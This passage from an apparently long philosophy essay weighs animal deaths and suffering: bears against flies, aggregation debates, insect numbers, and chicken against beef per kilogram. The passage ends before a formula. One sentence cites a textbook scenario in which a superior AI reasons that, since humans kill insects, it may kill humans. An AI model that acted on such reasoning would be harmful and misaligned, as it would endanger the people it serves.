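If small brains matter more per neuron, moral weight could rise with the number of neurons raised to a power below 1. Tomasik reaches a power of 2/5 by intuition. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, and he feels that the human matters at most 100 times as much. Applied to the 48,000-fold difference between the bear and the fruit fly, his rule gives:

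48,000^(2/5) ≈ 75 flies

This is far below 48,000, but the power comes from one person's feeling about cockroaches, so the calculation can't confirm that feeling. The objection that the two women raise to body mass also applies to brain size. Men have slightly larger brains than women on average, and nobody should conclude that their pain matters more. Someone who weights species by brain size could say we have good practical reasons to treat all people as equals. But that seems like the wrong explanation, because a man's headache doesn't actually matter more than a woman's.

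### One injury compared with a whole life

Brain size might matter less for a single injury than for everything an animal feels over its life. Tomasik illustrates this with a human brain of 100 billion neurons, which he treats as a million "insects" of 100,000 neurons each. Suppose that a tenth of these parts are suffering at any ordinary moment, and that a punch in the face raises the share to a fifth:

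Suffering parts before the punch: 100,000

Suffering parts after the punch: 200,000

Increase caused by the punch: 100,000

The person's brain is a million times as large as an insect's, but the punch adds the suffering of only 100,000 insects. Over ten ordinary minutes, however, the person's brain contains a million insect-minutes of suffering (100,000 × 10), while a real insect that suffers a tenth of the time has one insect-minute over the same ten minutes. Total suffering over a period of life is therefore a million times as great in the larger brain, in proportion to its size.

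Tomasik says the suffering added by the punch rises with the 5/6 power of brain size, since 1,000,000^(5/6) = 100,000. But his example uses only one brain size, so its numbers fit another rule equally well, on which an injury always adds suffering in a tenth of the brain. For a bear with 48,000 times as many neurons as a fly, one injury equals about 8,000 injuries to flies under the 5/6 power and 4,800 under the other rule.

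The numbers are invented, and Tomasik says he would care more about a real insect than about a part of a human brain with as many neurons. The distinction is still useful, because someone who thinks a bear's whole life contains 48,000 times as much feeling as the same length of a fly's life doesn't have to think each burn is 48,000 times as bad. The whole-life comparison also doesn't show how bad death is, because it concerns the suffering that comes with an animal's existence, not the good it loses by dying.

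### What an animal loses by dying

A painless death involves no suffering, so philosophers need another explanation of why it is bad. The deprivation account holds that death is bad for an individual when it makes their life as a whole go worse than it otherwise would have. Bradley applies this account to animals in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*. If a cow would have had more pleasure than pain in the years ahead, killing it makes its life worse overall and is therefore bad for it.

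Christopher Belshaw holds that death is bad only for those with desires that give them a reason to go on living. Bradley suggests that a cow can have such desires. He imagines a cannonball killing a cow as it walks towards some grass. The cow wanted the grass, and not only on the condition that it stayed alive. Ruth Cigman holds that death is bad only for those who understand it. But an animal can lose something good without knowing that it might lose it, and Bradley points out that Cigman's requirement would mean death is not bad for infants.

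Jeff McMahan accepts that death deprives animals of good lives but thinks the plain deprivation account gives too much weight to the length of the life lost. That account implies that the worst time to die is right after coming into existence, when the most life lies ahead. On that view, if we begin to exist at conception, a fertilised egg's death would be worse than a twenty-year-old's. In McMahan's time-relative interest account, how bad death is depends on how much good life the individual loses and how closely its mind is connected to its own future through memories, desires and intentions. An animal that lives mostly in the present therefore has only a weak interest in its distant future.

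Both accounts can imply that the bear's death is worse than the fly's without referring to size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bear has 15 more years to live and the fly 30 days, that the bear has ten times as much welfare as the fly on an average day, and that the bear's connection to its own future is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the fly.

| What we count | Bear | Fly | Flies equal to one bear |
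|---|---|---|---|
| Days lost | 5,475 | 30 | about 180 |
| Days × welfare per day | 5,475 | 3 | about 1,800 |
| Days × welfare per day × connection to the future | 2,737.5 | 0.15 | about 18,000 |

Nothing in the table would change if the fly were as heavy as the bear. The number for connection to the future is the most doubtful, because the fly needs to be connected only to the next 30 days, while the bear may have little connection to itself in 15 years. If the two connections were equally strong, the last row would fall back to 1,800.

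A smaller animal can also have more to lose than a larger one. A young mouse with a good year ahead of it may lose more by dying than a bear that would have died within a week anyway. Because small dogs tend to live longer than giant ones, the deprivation account usually implies that we should save a Chihuahua before a Great Dane of the same age.

*Moral Status*, a chapter by DeGrazia and Joseph Millum, gives another reason to consider some deaths worse than others. Like Singer, they count comparable interests equally. But a person usually has more interests than a simple animal, including relationships and long-term projects, so more is at stake in keeping the person alive. If a bear has more interests than a fly, the same reasoning could favour the bear.

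This difference in lifetimes might not matter if we judge each life by the standards of its own species. In the excerpt that Literary Hub published, Sebo describes an "equal weight view" on which the best possible ant life is as good for the ant as the best possible elephant life is for the elephant. Someone who holds this view could say that a fly killed halfway through its life loses as much as a bear killed halfway through its own. But this fits poorly with the common view that a person who loses 40 years loses more than one who loses four. If scientists found a way for other people to live to 160, dying at 40 would surely not become less bad for someone who would otherwise have lived to 80.

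### Objections to discounting an animal's future

In *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death* (2011), Harman rejects the view that animals' pain matters a great deal while killing them matters little. She tests McMahan's account with the example of Tommy, a sick horse. Without treatment, Tommy will have five comfortable years, then suffer horribly for several months and die. With surgery, he will suffer less severely for two weeks and then have 15 healthy years. Harman thinks Tommy should have the surgery. She argues that McMahan's account favours leaving him untreated, because it counts the two weeks of suffering in full but discounts the suffering five years away.

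McMahan replies that Tommy will still be alive in five years if nobody treats him, and will then have a strong interest in avoiding the suffering. That future interest counts as well as his present ones, so under the account Tommy should have the surgery. This answers the case as Harman describes it, but only because Tommy survives long enough to have the later interest with or without surgery.

The account does worse when the choice is between life and death. McMahan gives an example in which an animal will soon die painlessly unless someone saves it. If saved, it will have a few days of moderate happiness, then five years without pleasure or pain, and then a few weeks of intense suffering before it dies. If we go by its present interests, the happy days count almost fully and the distant suffering counts for little, so the account can favour saving the animal. McMahan admits that this is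 counterintuitive and tries to deal with such cases by adding a view about the ethics of causing individuals to exist.

How much a fly loses by dying depends largely on whether it has any connection to its own future. If its mind started afresh at every moment, it might lose nothing it had a stake in. But flies can learn to avoid a smell that came before a shock, so something lasts from one occasion to the next. This may be a much weaker connection than remembering the shock, and nobody knows how much it should count.

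### Bias or evidence

The bear might have more to lose for any of these reasons, but many people ranked it above the fly before hearing them. A debunking argument tries to undermine such a belief by explaining what causes it. If people would dismiss flies whether or not flies had much to lose, their dismissal is weak evidence that flies have little to lose.

Vinding lists several likely causes of the neglect of insects besides their smallness. One is inconvenience, which Tomasik also mentions. If insects could feel pain, people would have to accept that there is far more suffering than they had supposed. Cockroaches, maggots and spiders also disgust or frighten many people. Animal advocates have a further reason for neglecting insects, since their movement has traditionally focused on vertebrates and people tend to keep doing what they already do.

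Some of these causes have better evidence than others. The British survey answers about bees and flies fit disgust or usefulness better than size, and the experiment with large and small aliens detected no effect of size. Vinding acknowledges that inconvenience could partly explain why more people believe lobsters feel pain than believe ants do, because most people can avoid hurting lobsters more easily than stepping on ants.

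None of this proves the intuition false, since someone who hates flies could still be right that a fly has little to lose. Some biases also favour equality. Tomasik suspects that people who imagine consciousness as a single indivisible thing assume every mind has the same amount of it, without considering how different brains can be.

DeGrazia took people's lack of concern about insect sentience as a sign of insects' lower status, but he also considered how much equal status would demand of us. He argued in 2008 that even if scientists found compelling evidence that insects are sentient, we would presumably not have to work very hard to avoid harming them. Yet if all sentient beings had equal status, we would be routinely harming trillions of our equals. He found this very hard to believe, and took it as a reason to think that moral status comes in degrees.

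The argument is weakest where it infers insects' moral status from what we owe them. A duty can have limits because it demands too much of us, not because its beneficiaries matter less. Most people don't think they must give away nearly everything they own to help strangers in distant countries, but they don't conclude that those strangers have lower moral status. The reaction to insects could also reflect doubt about whether they feel anything, or a belief that their interests are weaker. DeGrazia and Millum's later view allows that some interests are weaker, while counting comparable ones equally.

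Tomasik asks whether we would accept giants stepping on us because they couldn't be bothered to look down. This is a fair test of whether smallness alone excuses harm, but it doesn't show how much a fly has at stake, because the people being stepped on still have human minds. He also quotes a warning from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence. A powerful machine that learned its morals from us might reason that, since humans kill insects, it may kill humans, whose brains are primitive compared with its own. Our pain would hurt as much as it does now even if the machine's mind were far greater than ours.

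Whether the intuition counts as evidence also depends on what morality is. If there are moral facts, an intuition that comes mainly from disgust is a poor guide to them. Tomasik thinks there is no objectively right answer about how to weight different minds, so on his view there is no fact for the intuition to get wrong. He can still ask whether he would keep it after learning where it came from. One test is to imagine a clean, harmless animal the size of a fly, with a bear's mind and lifespan. Anyone who would mourn its death as much as a bear's doesn't value the bear for its size.

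## Arguments over whether many small animals can outweigh a large one

Someone who thinks a bear has far more to lose than a fly may still have to save the flies if there are enough of them. Let w be how bad one fly's death is as a share of how bad the bear's death is. If the deaths add up, n flies outweigh the bear when:

n × w > 1, so n > 1/w

If a fly's death is a millionth as bad as a bear's, the deaths of more than a million flies are worse than the death of one bear. Giving flies a smaller weight only raises the number needed. Anyone who thinks the bear's death is worse than any number of fly deaths must either give flies a weight of exactly zero or deny that the deaths add up in this way. A weight of zero is hard to defend while there is a real chance that flies are sentient, so most of the argument is about whether the deaths add up.

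### Adding up every loss

Full aggregation is the view that enough small losses can always outweigh a large one. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends it with a case in which a vast number of people have mild headaches that will last another hour unless one innocent person dies. He argues that for some finite number of headaches, the death would be the better outcome.

Most people at first reject the claim that enough mild headaches are worse than one death, so Norcross argues for it in steps. Enough mild headaches are worse than one mildly sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on through worse injuries until enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive (so that A is worse than C whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C), the claim follows from these steps.

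A similar chain leads from the bear to the flies. Suppose that the deaths of 100 foxes are worse than the death of one bear, 100 mice worse than one fox, 100 lizards worse than one mouse, and 100 flies worse than one lizard. Then:

100 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 100 million flies

Replacing 100 with a larger number makes the total larger but still finite. To break the chain, someone has to name an animal whose death is worse than any number of deaths of the next animal down. The obvious place to do this is the step to insects, because it is less certain that they feel anything, but that doubt is only a reason to give flies less weight, and any weight above zero keeps the total finite.

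Norcross also argues that people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would almost certainly save many American lives, and the main cost would be inconvenience, yet most people don't think the government is obliged to impose one. One reply is that a high speed limit only lets people die, while curing the headaches requires killing someone. Norcross answers with the case of Fred, who is running for a train with the only cure for a town's headaches when he passes a drowning baby. Leaving the baby to drown seems as wrong as killing someone to cure the headaches, so the difference between killing and letting die can't explain why people object to the killing.

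*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) uses small risks to compare one death with many headaches. If five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death, about five of them will die, which is worse than one death. But it seems better for each of them to run that risk than to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. If so, one death is better than five million such headaches. This argument is persuasive when the people who run the risk also avoid the headache, but less so for a bear weighed against many flies, because the bear gains nothing when the flies survive.

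### Refusing to add

Taurek, in *Should the Numbers Count*, denies that five deaths are simply worse than one. He imagines having a drug that could save either five strangers or one person, David, who needs all of it. If he knew and liked David, he might well give David the drug, and he finds this hard to reconcile with a duty to prevent the worse outcome. Where he has no such preference, he suggests tossing a coin to give each person an equal chance.

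If we refuse to add up losses across animals, the bear comes ahead of any number of flies, as long as it has more to lose than each of them. But this gives strange results when the animals are alike, since we could toss a coin between saving one bear and saving a million bears. It also magnifies small differences, because if a bear had slightly more to lose than a deer, we would have to save one bear over a billion deer. Jakob Lohmar makes the same objection in *The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species*, comparing one human death with a billion cases of paralysis.

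In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that Taurek's permission to save David applies only to people with a special tie to him. Someone may save her own arm rather than a stranger's life, but a bystander who would lose nothing either way should save the life. So even if David's friend may favour him, that doesn't show that numbers are irrelevant to everyone else.

Taurek also says he can't understand how separate people's pains could add up. Parfit points out that one person can sensibly judge that 50 minor headaches would involve more suffering than one migraine, and that there is about as much suffering if the 50 headaches are spread over 50 people. The writer C. S. Lewis had objected that nobody feels the total of different people's pain. Parfit answers that nobody feels the total of one person's pain over a week either, and it would be absurd to conclude that a week of pain is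 no worse than a moment of it.

This is a good reply to the claim that suffering can't be added at all, but it doesn't prove that many slight pains can outweigh one terrible pain. Parfit considers why someone might deny that they can. One possible reason is that we should give priority to whoever would be worst off. Parfit thinks we should judge who is worst off over whole lives, so giving them priority is unlikely to favour the bear. A bear that dies at ten has already lived far longer than any fly, and its life has probably been richer, so the flies would be worse off.

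### Adding up only the losses that are large enough

Partial aggregation is an attempt to keep what is plausible in both views. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggested that cases of permanent paralysis could be relevant when a life is at stake, but mild headaches could not. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, turned this idea into a principle called "Aggregate Relevant Claims", and Mann (2026) develops and defends a view of the same kind. Voorhoeve's principle has five parts:

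1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Two claims compete if we can't satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the individual would gain and the worse off it would otherwise be.
4. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. We should choose the option with the greatest total strength of claims that count.

The result for the bear and the flies depends on whether the harm is pain or death. On the rough estimates based on Rethink Priorities' medians, about 40 flies in the worst pain they can feel equal one bear in the worst pain it can feel, and about 6,000 whole fly lives equal one bear's. If a claim counts only when it is at least a hundredth as strong as its strongest competitor, a fly's pain counts against the bear's and 41 flies outweigh it, but a fly's life doesn't count against the bear's, so no number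 of flies would be enough. The cut-off of a hundredth is invented, but any cut-off between a fortieth and a six-thousandth would give the same result.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims count by asking us to imagine having the weaker claim and caring about ourselves as much as morality allows. Someone about to become paraplegic may use her own resources to prevent it rather than save a stranger's life, but someone about to get a headache may not do the same. So of these two harms, only paraplegia counts against a death. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophers and philosophy students, 63.9 per cent gave this pair of answers, though Voorhoeve warns that the survey probably attracted people with an interest in the question.

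Voorhoeve designed the test for patients competing for health care, and applying it to animals could have the surprising result that a fly's life counts against a bear's. Morality doesn't usually require anyone to die for a stranger, even one with much more life ahead. A man of 85 may take the last dose of a medicine he owns, even if a child also needs it. If a fly could choose, it might likewise be permitted to save itself rather than the bear. A defender of partial aggregation could reply that this permission no longer applies when the other's loss is thousands of times larger, but would have to argue for that limit separately.

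Joe Horton argues in *Always Aggregate* (2018) that partial aggregation faces a fatal dilemma. According to Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, some versions allow a losing group to overtake a winning one even though more and stronger claims have been added to the winning group than to the losing one. On other versions, two groups that would each win separately can lose to their two rivals when the groups on each side are combined.

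In an invented example of the first problem, 10,000 flies each have a claim of strength 1, a dog has a claim of strength 100, and the cut-off is again a hundredth. The flies win by 10,000 to 100. Then a bear with a claim of 5,010 and another thousand flies join the flies' side, and a bear with a claim of 5,000 joins the dog's side. The flies no longer count, because their claims are too weak compared with 5,000. The dog still counts against 5,010, so its side wins by 5,100 to 5,010, even though the flies' side gained more. Hart replies that Horton's problem is neither fatal nor a true dilemma.

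Horton also objects that partial aggregation goes wrong in cases with risk and repeated decisions. Suppose a ranger can save ten million flies by driving to a certain spot, with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting and killing a bear. That risk might be small enough for the flies' lives to count against it, in which case she should drive. If she makes a million such trips, she will save ten trillion flies and can expect to kill about one bear. Yet partial aggregation could forbid her from killing one bear to save ten trillion flies in a single choice.

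Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same problem arises without risk, and attributes it to Horton's assumptions about how separate choices should fit together over time. Those assumptions also conflict with common views about other cases, such as those where someone is free to choose either of two options. If Wu is right, partial aggregation can still be defended, but its supporters must accept that a series of permissible choices can lead to an outcome that would be wrong to choose in one step.

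### A species with far more to lose than humans

Partial aggregation seems to give humans a simple reason to put themselves ahead of insects. Lohmar sets out that reason and then rejects it. He calls a species "low-welfare" if its welfare range over a lifetime is several orders of magnitude smaller than a human's. A species with half the human range doesn't qualify, but one with less than 0.1 per cent of it does. The argument runs:

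1. The most we can do for a member of a low-welfare species is tiny compared with saving a human life.
2. Benefits to others can't outweigh a benefit to one individual if each of them is tiny by comparison, however many there are.
3. So no number of benefits to low-welfare animals can outweigh saving a human life.

The second premise explains why headaches don't outweigh a death. To test it, Lohmar imagines a species whose members live so long, or feel so intensely, that the range of human welfare is tiny compared with theirs. Suppose we could give one of them a benefit a million times as large as the largest possible human benefit, or use the same resources to give that largest human benefit to a billion people. Helping the people would do a thousand times as much good in total. The second premise still implies that we should help the one being, however many people we could help instead.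 Lohmar thinks this is clearly wrong.

His example resembles Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gets more out of every resource than everyone else does together. But Lohmar needs a weaker judgement than Nozick's critics of utilitarianism do, because in his case the people gain more in total. He allows that the being might come before one human, or even a million. He also thinks this judgement is less open to suspicion than our dismissal of insects. People benefit from taking priority over insects, but they have little to gain from a verdict about beings that, as far as anyone knows, don't exist. (He notes that artificial minds might one day be such beings.)

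Lohmar adds two arguments in favour of small animals. The first is about fairness. If human lives always came first, we should never spend money on low-welfare animals, however many we could help, because there is almost always a charity that could use the money to save a human life. We arguably shouldn't even spend a minute letting a trapped bee out of a room, since those minutes add up to time that could help a person. Lohmar compares this with always saving one healthy person over any number of disabled people whose lives contain less welfare, which would obviously be unfair.

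The second argument, about empathy, is that a bee's life may be short and its pleasures faint, but its life is all it has, and its greatest joy is the best thing that can happen to it. Bees may be unable to think about their lives in this way, but Lohmar asks what view of such a life would be fitting. He thinks it would be arrogant to treat bees' greatest goods as irrelevant whenever ours are at stake.

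### Keeping headaches from outweighing lives

Lohmar still wants to say that no number of headaches outweighs a human life, so he measures each benefit in two ways, by its absolute size and by its size relative to what the individual's life can contain. A benefit counts against another if it is large enough compared with the other on either measure.

The table applies this rule with invented numbers. A human has a welfare range of 10,000 units, a bee has 1, and a member of the imaginary species has 100 million. Saving a life provides the individual's whole range, curing a headache provides 1 unit, and a benefit counts if it is at least a hundredth as large as the competing benefit on either measure.

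| Benefit | Set against | Absolute size | Relative size | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curing a headache | A human life | 1/10,000 | 1/10,000 | No |
| Curing a headache | A bee's life | 1 | 1/10,000 | Yes |
| A human life | A life in the imaginary species | 1/10,000 | 1 | Yes |
| A bee's life | A human life | 1/10,000 | 1 | Yes |

We need both measures. If we used only relative size, we would have to save one bee rather than spare all of humanity a headache. Human lives would never count against a life in the imaginary species if we used only absolute size. If we replace the human with a bear and the bee with a fly, the fly's life counts, and enough flies outweigh the bear.

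But the principle conflicts with the transitivity that Norcross relies on. With the numbers in the table, 20,000 bees' lives outweigh one human life, and 30,000 headaches outweigh 20,000 bees' lives, yet no number of headaches outweighs the human life. A supporter could reply, in the spirit of Wu's reply to Horton, that the principle is a guide to choosing between two options and doesn't rank all outcomes from best to worst. Someone who finds this reply unsatisfying has a reason to return to full aggregation.

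### Where a defender of partial aggregation can resist

One could reply to Lohmar that a benefit above some absolute size always counts. A human life is above that threshold, so human lives count against any larger life, but a fly's life is below it. Lohmar calls this suspiciously convenient. The imaginary beings would presumably set the threshold above the largest human benefit, and nothing shows that ours is the right one.

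Another way is to claim that some goods are better than any amount of other goods. Dorsey (2009) argues from the nature of human well-being that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life. If human lives contain goods of this kind and flies' lives do not, humans could take priority without any cut-off based on size. This would give less support to ranking a bear above many flies, unless bears' lives contain such goods too. Lohmar replies that the imaginary species might have goods superior to all of ours in the same way, and asks whether we would then accept that its members always come first.

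The arguments from fairness and empathy seem easier to resist. Fairness might require us to give insects some of our help without implying that enough of them outweigh a person when we must choose. A hospital can reserve money for minor ailments and still treat the dying patient first in an emergency. The argument from empathy may imply too much. If a benefit's weight depends on its size relative to the best a creature can feel, then the best moment of an extremely simple creature would count against a human life. Lohmar says that neither argument is decisive and calls his conclusion very preliminary.

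### Kagan's hierarchy

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan defends a hierarchy in which animals with less developed minds have a lower moral status. The same amount of welfare then counts for less in a fly than in a bear, so there can be two discounts. Suppose that a fly loses a six-thousandth as much as a bear by dying, and that its status gives each unit of its welfare a hundredth of the weight:

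1/6,000 × 1/100 = 1/600,000

If a bear counts as much as 600,000 flies and losses can be added across animals, more than 600,000 flies would outweigh the bear. Such a hierarchy affects how many small animals it takes to outweigh a large one, but it doesn't give large animals absolute priority.

The bear's higher status could matter more when someone has to kill the bear, not merely fail to save it. Kahane and Caviola report that Kagan finds it intuitive to kill one rabbit to save five, though he doubts that a sharp line between persons and all other animals can be sustained. He doesn't believe in rights against being killed, but he therefore recommends that people who do extend them to animals, with weaker protection for those of lower status. If killing the bear had to do ten times as much good as harm, it would be justified only if it saved more than six million flies.

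A hierarchy may also have levels above humans. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) find it suspiciously self-serving to place humans just above a threshold that gives them priority over every other animal while denying that any being could be above a higher threshold.

### From pigs to nematodes

These arguments matter in practice largely because small animals far outnumber large ones. Vinding uses a sequence to show how quickly the numbers rise as animals get smaller.

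| Group | Alive at one time | Average neurons | Total neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed pigs | 780 million | 2.2 billion | 1.7 × 10^18 |
| Farmed chickens | 33 billion | 200 million | 6.6 × 10^18 |
| Fish | 10^15 | 1 million | 10^21 |
| Land arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) | 10^19 | 15,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Nematodes (tiny worms) | 10^21 | 300 | 3 × 10^23 |

Vinding challenges animal advocates who put chickens and fish first because of their numbers, since the same reasoning seems to lead on to insects. He doesn't think the line between vertebrates and invertebrates justifies stopping at fish. The last common ancestor of humans and insects lived roughly 100 to 200 million years before that of humans and fish, a gap about as large as the earlier steps in the sequence. He doesn't claim that neurons measure moral weight, or that we should focus mostly on nematodes.

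The sequence need not continue forever, because the chance of sentience may fall faster than the numbers rise. Nematodes have a simple ring of nerves, and their neurons lack the electrical spikes that other animals' neurons use to send signals. By Vinding's figures, all nematodes together have only twice as many neurons as all land arthropods. So even someone who weights animals by neurons should expect less total feeling in nematodes than in land arthropods if nematodes are less than half as likely to be sentient.

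Vinding agrees with partial aggregationists that small pains can't add up to something worse than extreme suffering. But he thinks some insects may suffer extremely, and there are so many of them that even a modest chance of this implies a great deal of extreme suffering in expectation. He asks whether we would rather spend one day as a chicken in a battery cage or a million days as an insect, reborn each day to be burned or crushed alive. He doubts we would find it easy to choose the insect's life.

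Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar calculation for humans. If each of the world's roughly 10^19 insects has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain:

10^19 × 1/1,000,000 = 10^13 human equivalents

That is more than a thousand times the number of humans alive. Even if the chance that insects have this capacity is only 10 per cent, the expected total is more than a hundred times the human total.

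*The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) applies Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" to ants. Classical utilitarians want to produce the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain. A million people with a million units of pleasure each have 10^12 units in total. Two million people with 999,999 units each have nearly twice as much, so a utilitarian prefers the larger population. If we repeat this step often enough, we end up preferring an enormous population whose members have one unit each, which is Parfit's conclusion. By the same reasoning, if a population of ants would have more pleasure in total than a population of humans, a utilitarian should bring the ants into existence, other things being equal.

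Sebo accepts this in principle but recognises that others may prefer to give up part of utilitarianism. They could deny that human and ant well-being are comparable, that the world with the most total pleasure is best, or that we must always bring about the best world.

Even a utilitarian may have practical reasons not to create more insects. Many insects die soon after hatching, and their lives may contain more pain than pleasure. If so, a larger population would make the world worse, and a painless death might not harm a typical fly. The large numbers would then be a reason to reduce insects' suffering rather than to create more of them or prolong their lives. Sebo also thinks that humans know too little about helping insects, though he regards this as a temporary obstacle because people can learn. He adds that human survival may matter more for the welfare of other beings in the long run.

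### Small chances of sentience

Doubts about sentience add another term to the inequality. If p is the probability that flies are sentient and w is the weight of a fly's death if they are, the expected loss from the flies' deaths exceeds the loss of the bear when:

n × p × w > 1

With a 10 per cent chance that flies are sentient, and a moral weight of a millionth of a bear's if they are, it takes more than ten million flies to outweigh one bear. Saving 20 million would be worth saving two bears in expectation. But either all the flies of this species are sentient or none are, so there is a 90 per cent chance that we would let a bear die without benefiting any fly.

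The problem becomes more extreme with microbes. Sebo calls it "Pascal's bugging", after Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for money and promises an ever larger reward. If the reward grows faster than the chance of receiving it shrinks, someone who goes by expected value eventually has to pay. Similarly, a large enough population of microbes could outweigh every animal, even if microbes are almost certainly not sentient.

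Suppose that a million flies have a 10 per cent chance of being sentient and would each gain 1 unit of welfare if they are. The expected gain is 100,000 units. Suppose also that 10^30 microbes would each gain a trillionth of a unit if they are sentient:

| Chance that microbes are sentient | Expected gain for the microbes |
|---|---|
| One in a quadrillion | 1,000 units |
| One in a trillion | 1 million units |

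Whether flies or microbes come first depends on which of the two estimates is used, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion.

Some philosophers respond by ignoring extremely small probabilities, which avoids the problem, but it's hard to say where the cut-off should be. Sebo thinks we should accept the conclusion in theory, because human bias would make it seem absurd even if it were true. In practice, he thinks, we may know so little about how to help microbes that considering them rarely changes what we should do.

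It would be a mistake to dismiss insects as too unlikely to be sentient, whatever we decide about microbes. Rethink Priorities gave ants an average probability of sentience of 0.30, and people take precautions against much less likely harms. But a general appeal to caution doesn't settle whether many small animals outweigh a large one. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will kill either a neighbour or a colony of ten million ants. Saving the neighbour avoids a certain harm, while saving the ants avoids a possible harm that might be greater, so each choice is cautious in one way and reckless in another.

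### How much this could demand

If insects' interests outweigh humans', people might have to give up most of what they care about. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong ask why it wouldn't be proportionate to raze London, given how many insects and other animals die there. They don't say whether we should accept such conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them.

In his 2025 book *The Moral Circle*, Sebo tries to soften the demands on humans. He argues that they may give themselves some priority because they need to look after themselves to help others, and that they should look for policies that benefit both humans and animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that his principles justify such a mild conclusion. They say that if insects' interests vastly outweigh ours, asking people to favour themselves a little less is like asking a slave owner to beat his slaves slightly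 less.

A better limit comes from Parfit's reply to Taurek. If someone may save her own arm rather than a stranger's life, she may presumably keep her home and most of her income, even if giving them up would do more good for insects. But this permission doesn't apply when she would lose nothing either way. A ranger who can save either a bear or a hundred million flies with equal ease still has to decide whether the badness of the flies' deaths adds up.

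## A worked case: beef, chicken and fish

Someone who replaces beef with the same weight of chicken causes many more animals to die. Animal advocates call this the small animal replacement problem. EA Forum's *Small animal replacement problem* defines it as the concern that people who change their diet to do less harm may do more by eating smaller animals in place of larger ones. Whether they do more harm depends on how we count the animals.

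According to Our World in Data's *What are the trade-offs between animal welfare and the environmental impact of meat* (2024), a cow yields about 360 kg of meat and a chicken about 1.7 kg:

360 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 212 chickens

*The case for a comprehensive meat tax* treats a pound of beef as 1/900 of a cow and a pound of poultry as 1/5 of a chicken, which gives a similar figure of 180 chickens to match the meat from one cow.

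### Deaths, days, kilograms and welfare ranges

If we count deaths, chicken is 212 times as bad as beef. But this ignores how long the animals live on farms, which matters more to anyone who objects mainly to their suffering. If a chicken lives 42 days and a beef animal 550:

212 × 42 = 8,904 days

8,904 ÷ 550 ≈ 16

Both ages are reasonable, though they vary by country. Chickens live 35 to 40 days on intensive French farms (Espinosa and Treich, 2024, *The Animal-Welfare Levy*), while the US average was 47 or 48 days between 1990 and 2010 (National Chicken Council, *1925 to Present*). American beef cattle are slaughtered at 12 to 22 months (eXtension, *What is the age range for butchering steers*), and slaughter ages for British males peak at 22 to 23 months (AHDB, *Age at slaughter trends in GB cattle*). The most extreme combinations of these ages give ratios of about 11 and 28.

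Shah and Peacock cite a higher estimate, that animals spend 18 to 40 times as many days in factory farms to produce chicken or eggs as to produce beef with the same calories. The estimate excludes time on pasture, where many beef cattle spend part of their lives.

The two meats are almost equal by body mass. American cattle averaged 1,418 lb (643 kg) at slaughter in October 2024, according to USDA's *Livestock Slaughter* (2024). Young chickens averaged 6.72 lb (3.05 kg) a year later, according to USDA's *Poultry Slaughter* (2025), so 212 chickens weigh 646 kg. The match is this close partly by luck, but any two animals that yield a similar share of their weight as meat will be about equal on this measure. Someone who weights deaths by body mass therefore has almost no reason to prefer one meat to the other. If the same person also weights each day of suffering by body mass, beef is 13 times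 as bad as chicken, because the cow lives 13 times as long.

Rethink Priorities estimates welfare ranges from traits that may indicate feeling, but it did not include cattle. If a cow's range is the same as a pig's, a chicken's day has 0.64 times the weight of a cow's on the 2023 medians and 0.91 times on the means in the group's later book. Weighting by cortical neurons gives a much lower figure, about a sixth by the counts Scott Alexander used. Espinosa and Treich also use neurons, and give dairy cows more than ten times the weight of chickens.

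| What we count | 360 kg of beef | 360 kg of chicken | Chicken compared with beef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1 | 212 | 212 times |
| Days lived | 550 | 8,904 | 16 times |
| Days × welfare range (book) | 242 | 3,562 | 15 times |
| Days × welfare range (2023 medians) | 283 | 2,956 | 10 times |
| Days × cortical neurons (human = 1) | 10.4 | 27.8 | 2.7 times |
| Body mass at slaughter | 643 kg | 646 kg | Equal |

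### The weight at which the two meats are equal

Instead of choosing a weight for chickens, we can work out how low it must be for chicken and beef to be equally bad. Let w be the weight of a chicken's death compared with a cow's, and v the weight of a chicken's day compared with a cow's:

212 × w = 1, so w = 1/212

8,904 × v = 550, so v ≈ 1/16

If a day on a farm is more than a sixteenth as bad for a chicken as for a cow, chicken is worse than beef in terms of suffering on farms. Even a weight of a tenth, roughly what Espinosa and Treich use, is above that threshold.

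A chicken's death is also likely to be above its break-even weight. If a chicken could otherwise have had six more good years and a cow 18, and the chicken's welfare range is 0.64 of the cow's, then the chicken's death is about a fifth as bad as the cow's. That is more than 40 times the break-even weight. But this comparison is somewhat artificial. Chickens bred for meat grow so fast that they have many health problems, so few might live another six good years. Most farm animals would also never have existed if nobody had wanted to eat them.

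### Adding the conditions of life

A day on a farm can be much worse for one animal than for another. Our World in Data describes a British study of farm conditions in which chicken farms failed most of the minimum standards for a good life. Beef farms met all of them except the one for a healthy body type, and pig farms came in between.

Espinosa and Treich put numbers on such differences. They score an animal from 0 to 4 on how badly its life violates each of five freedoms, such as freedom from pain and freedom to behave naturally. The points add up to a total between 0 and 20. A day's welfare is then:

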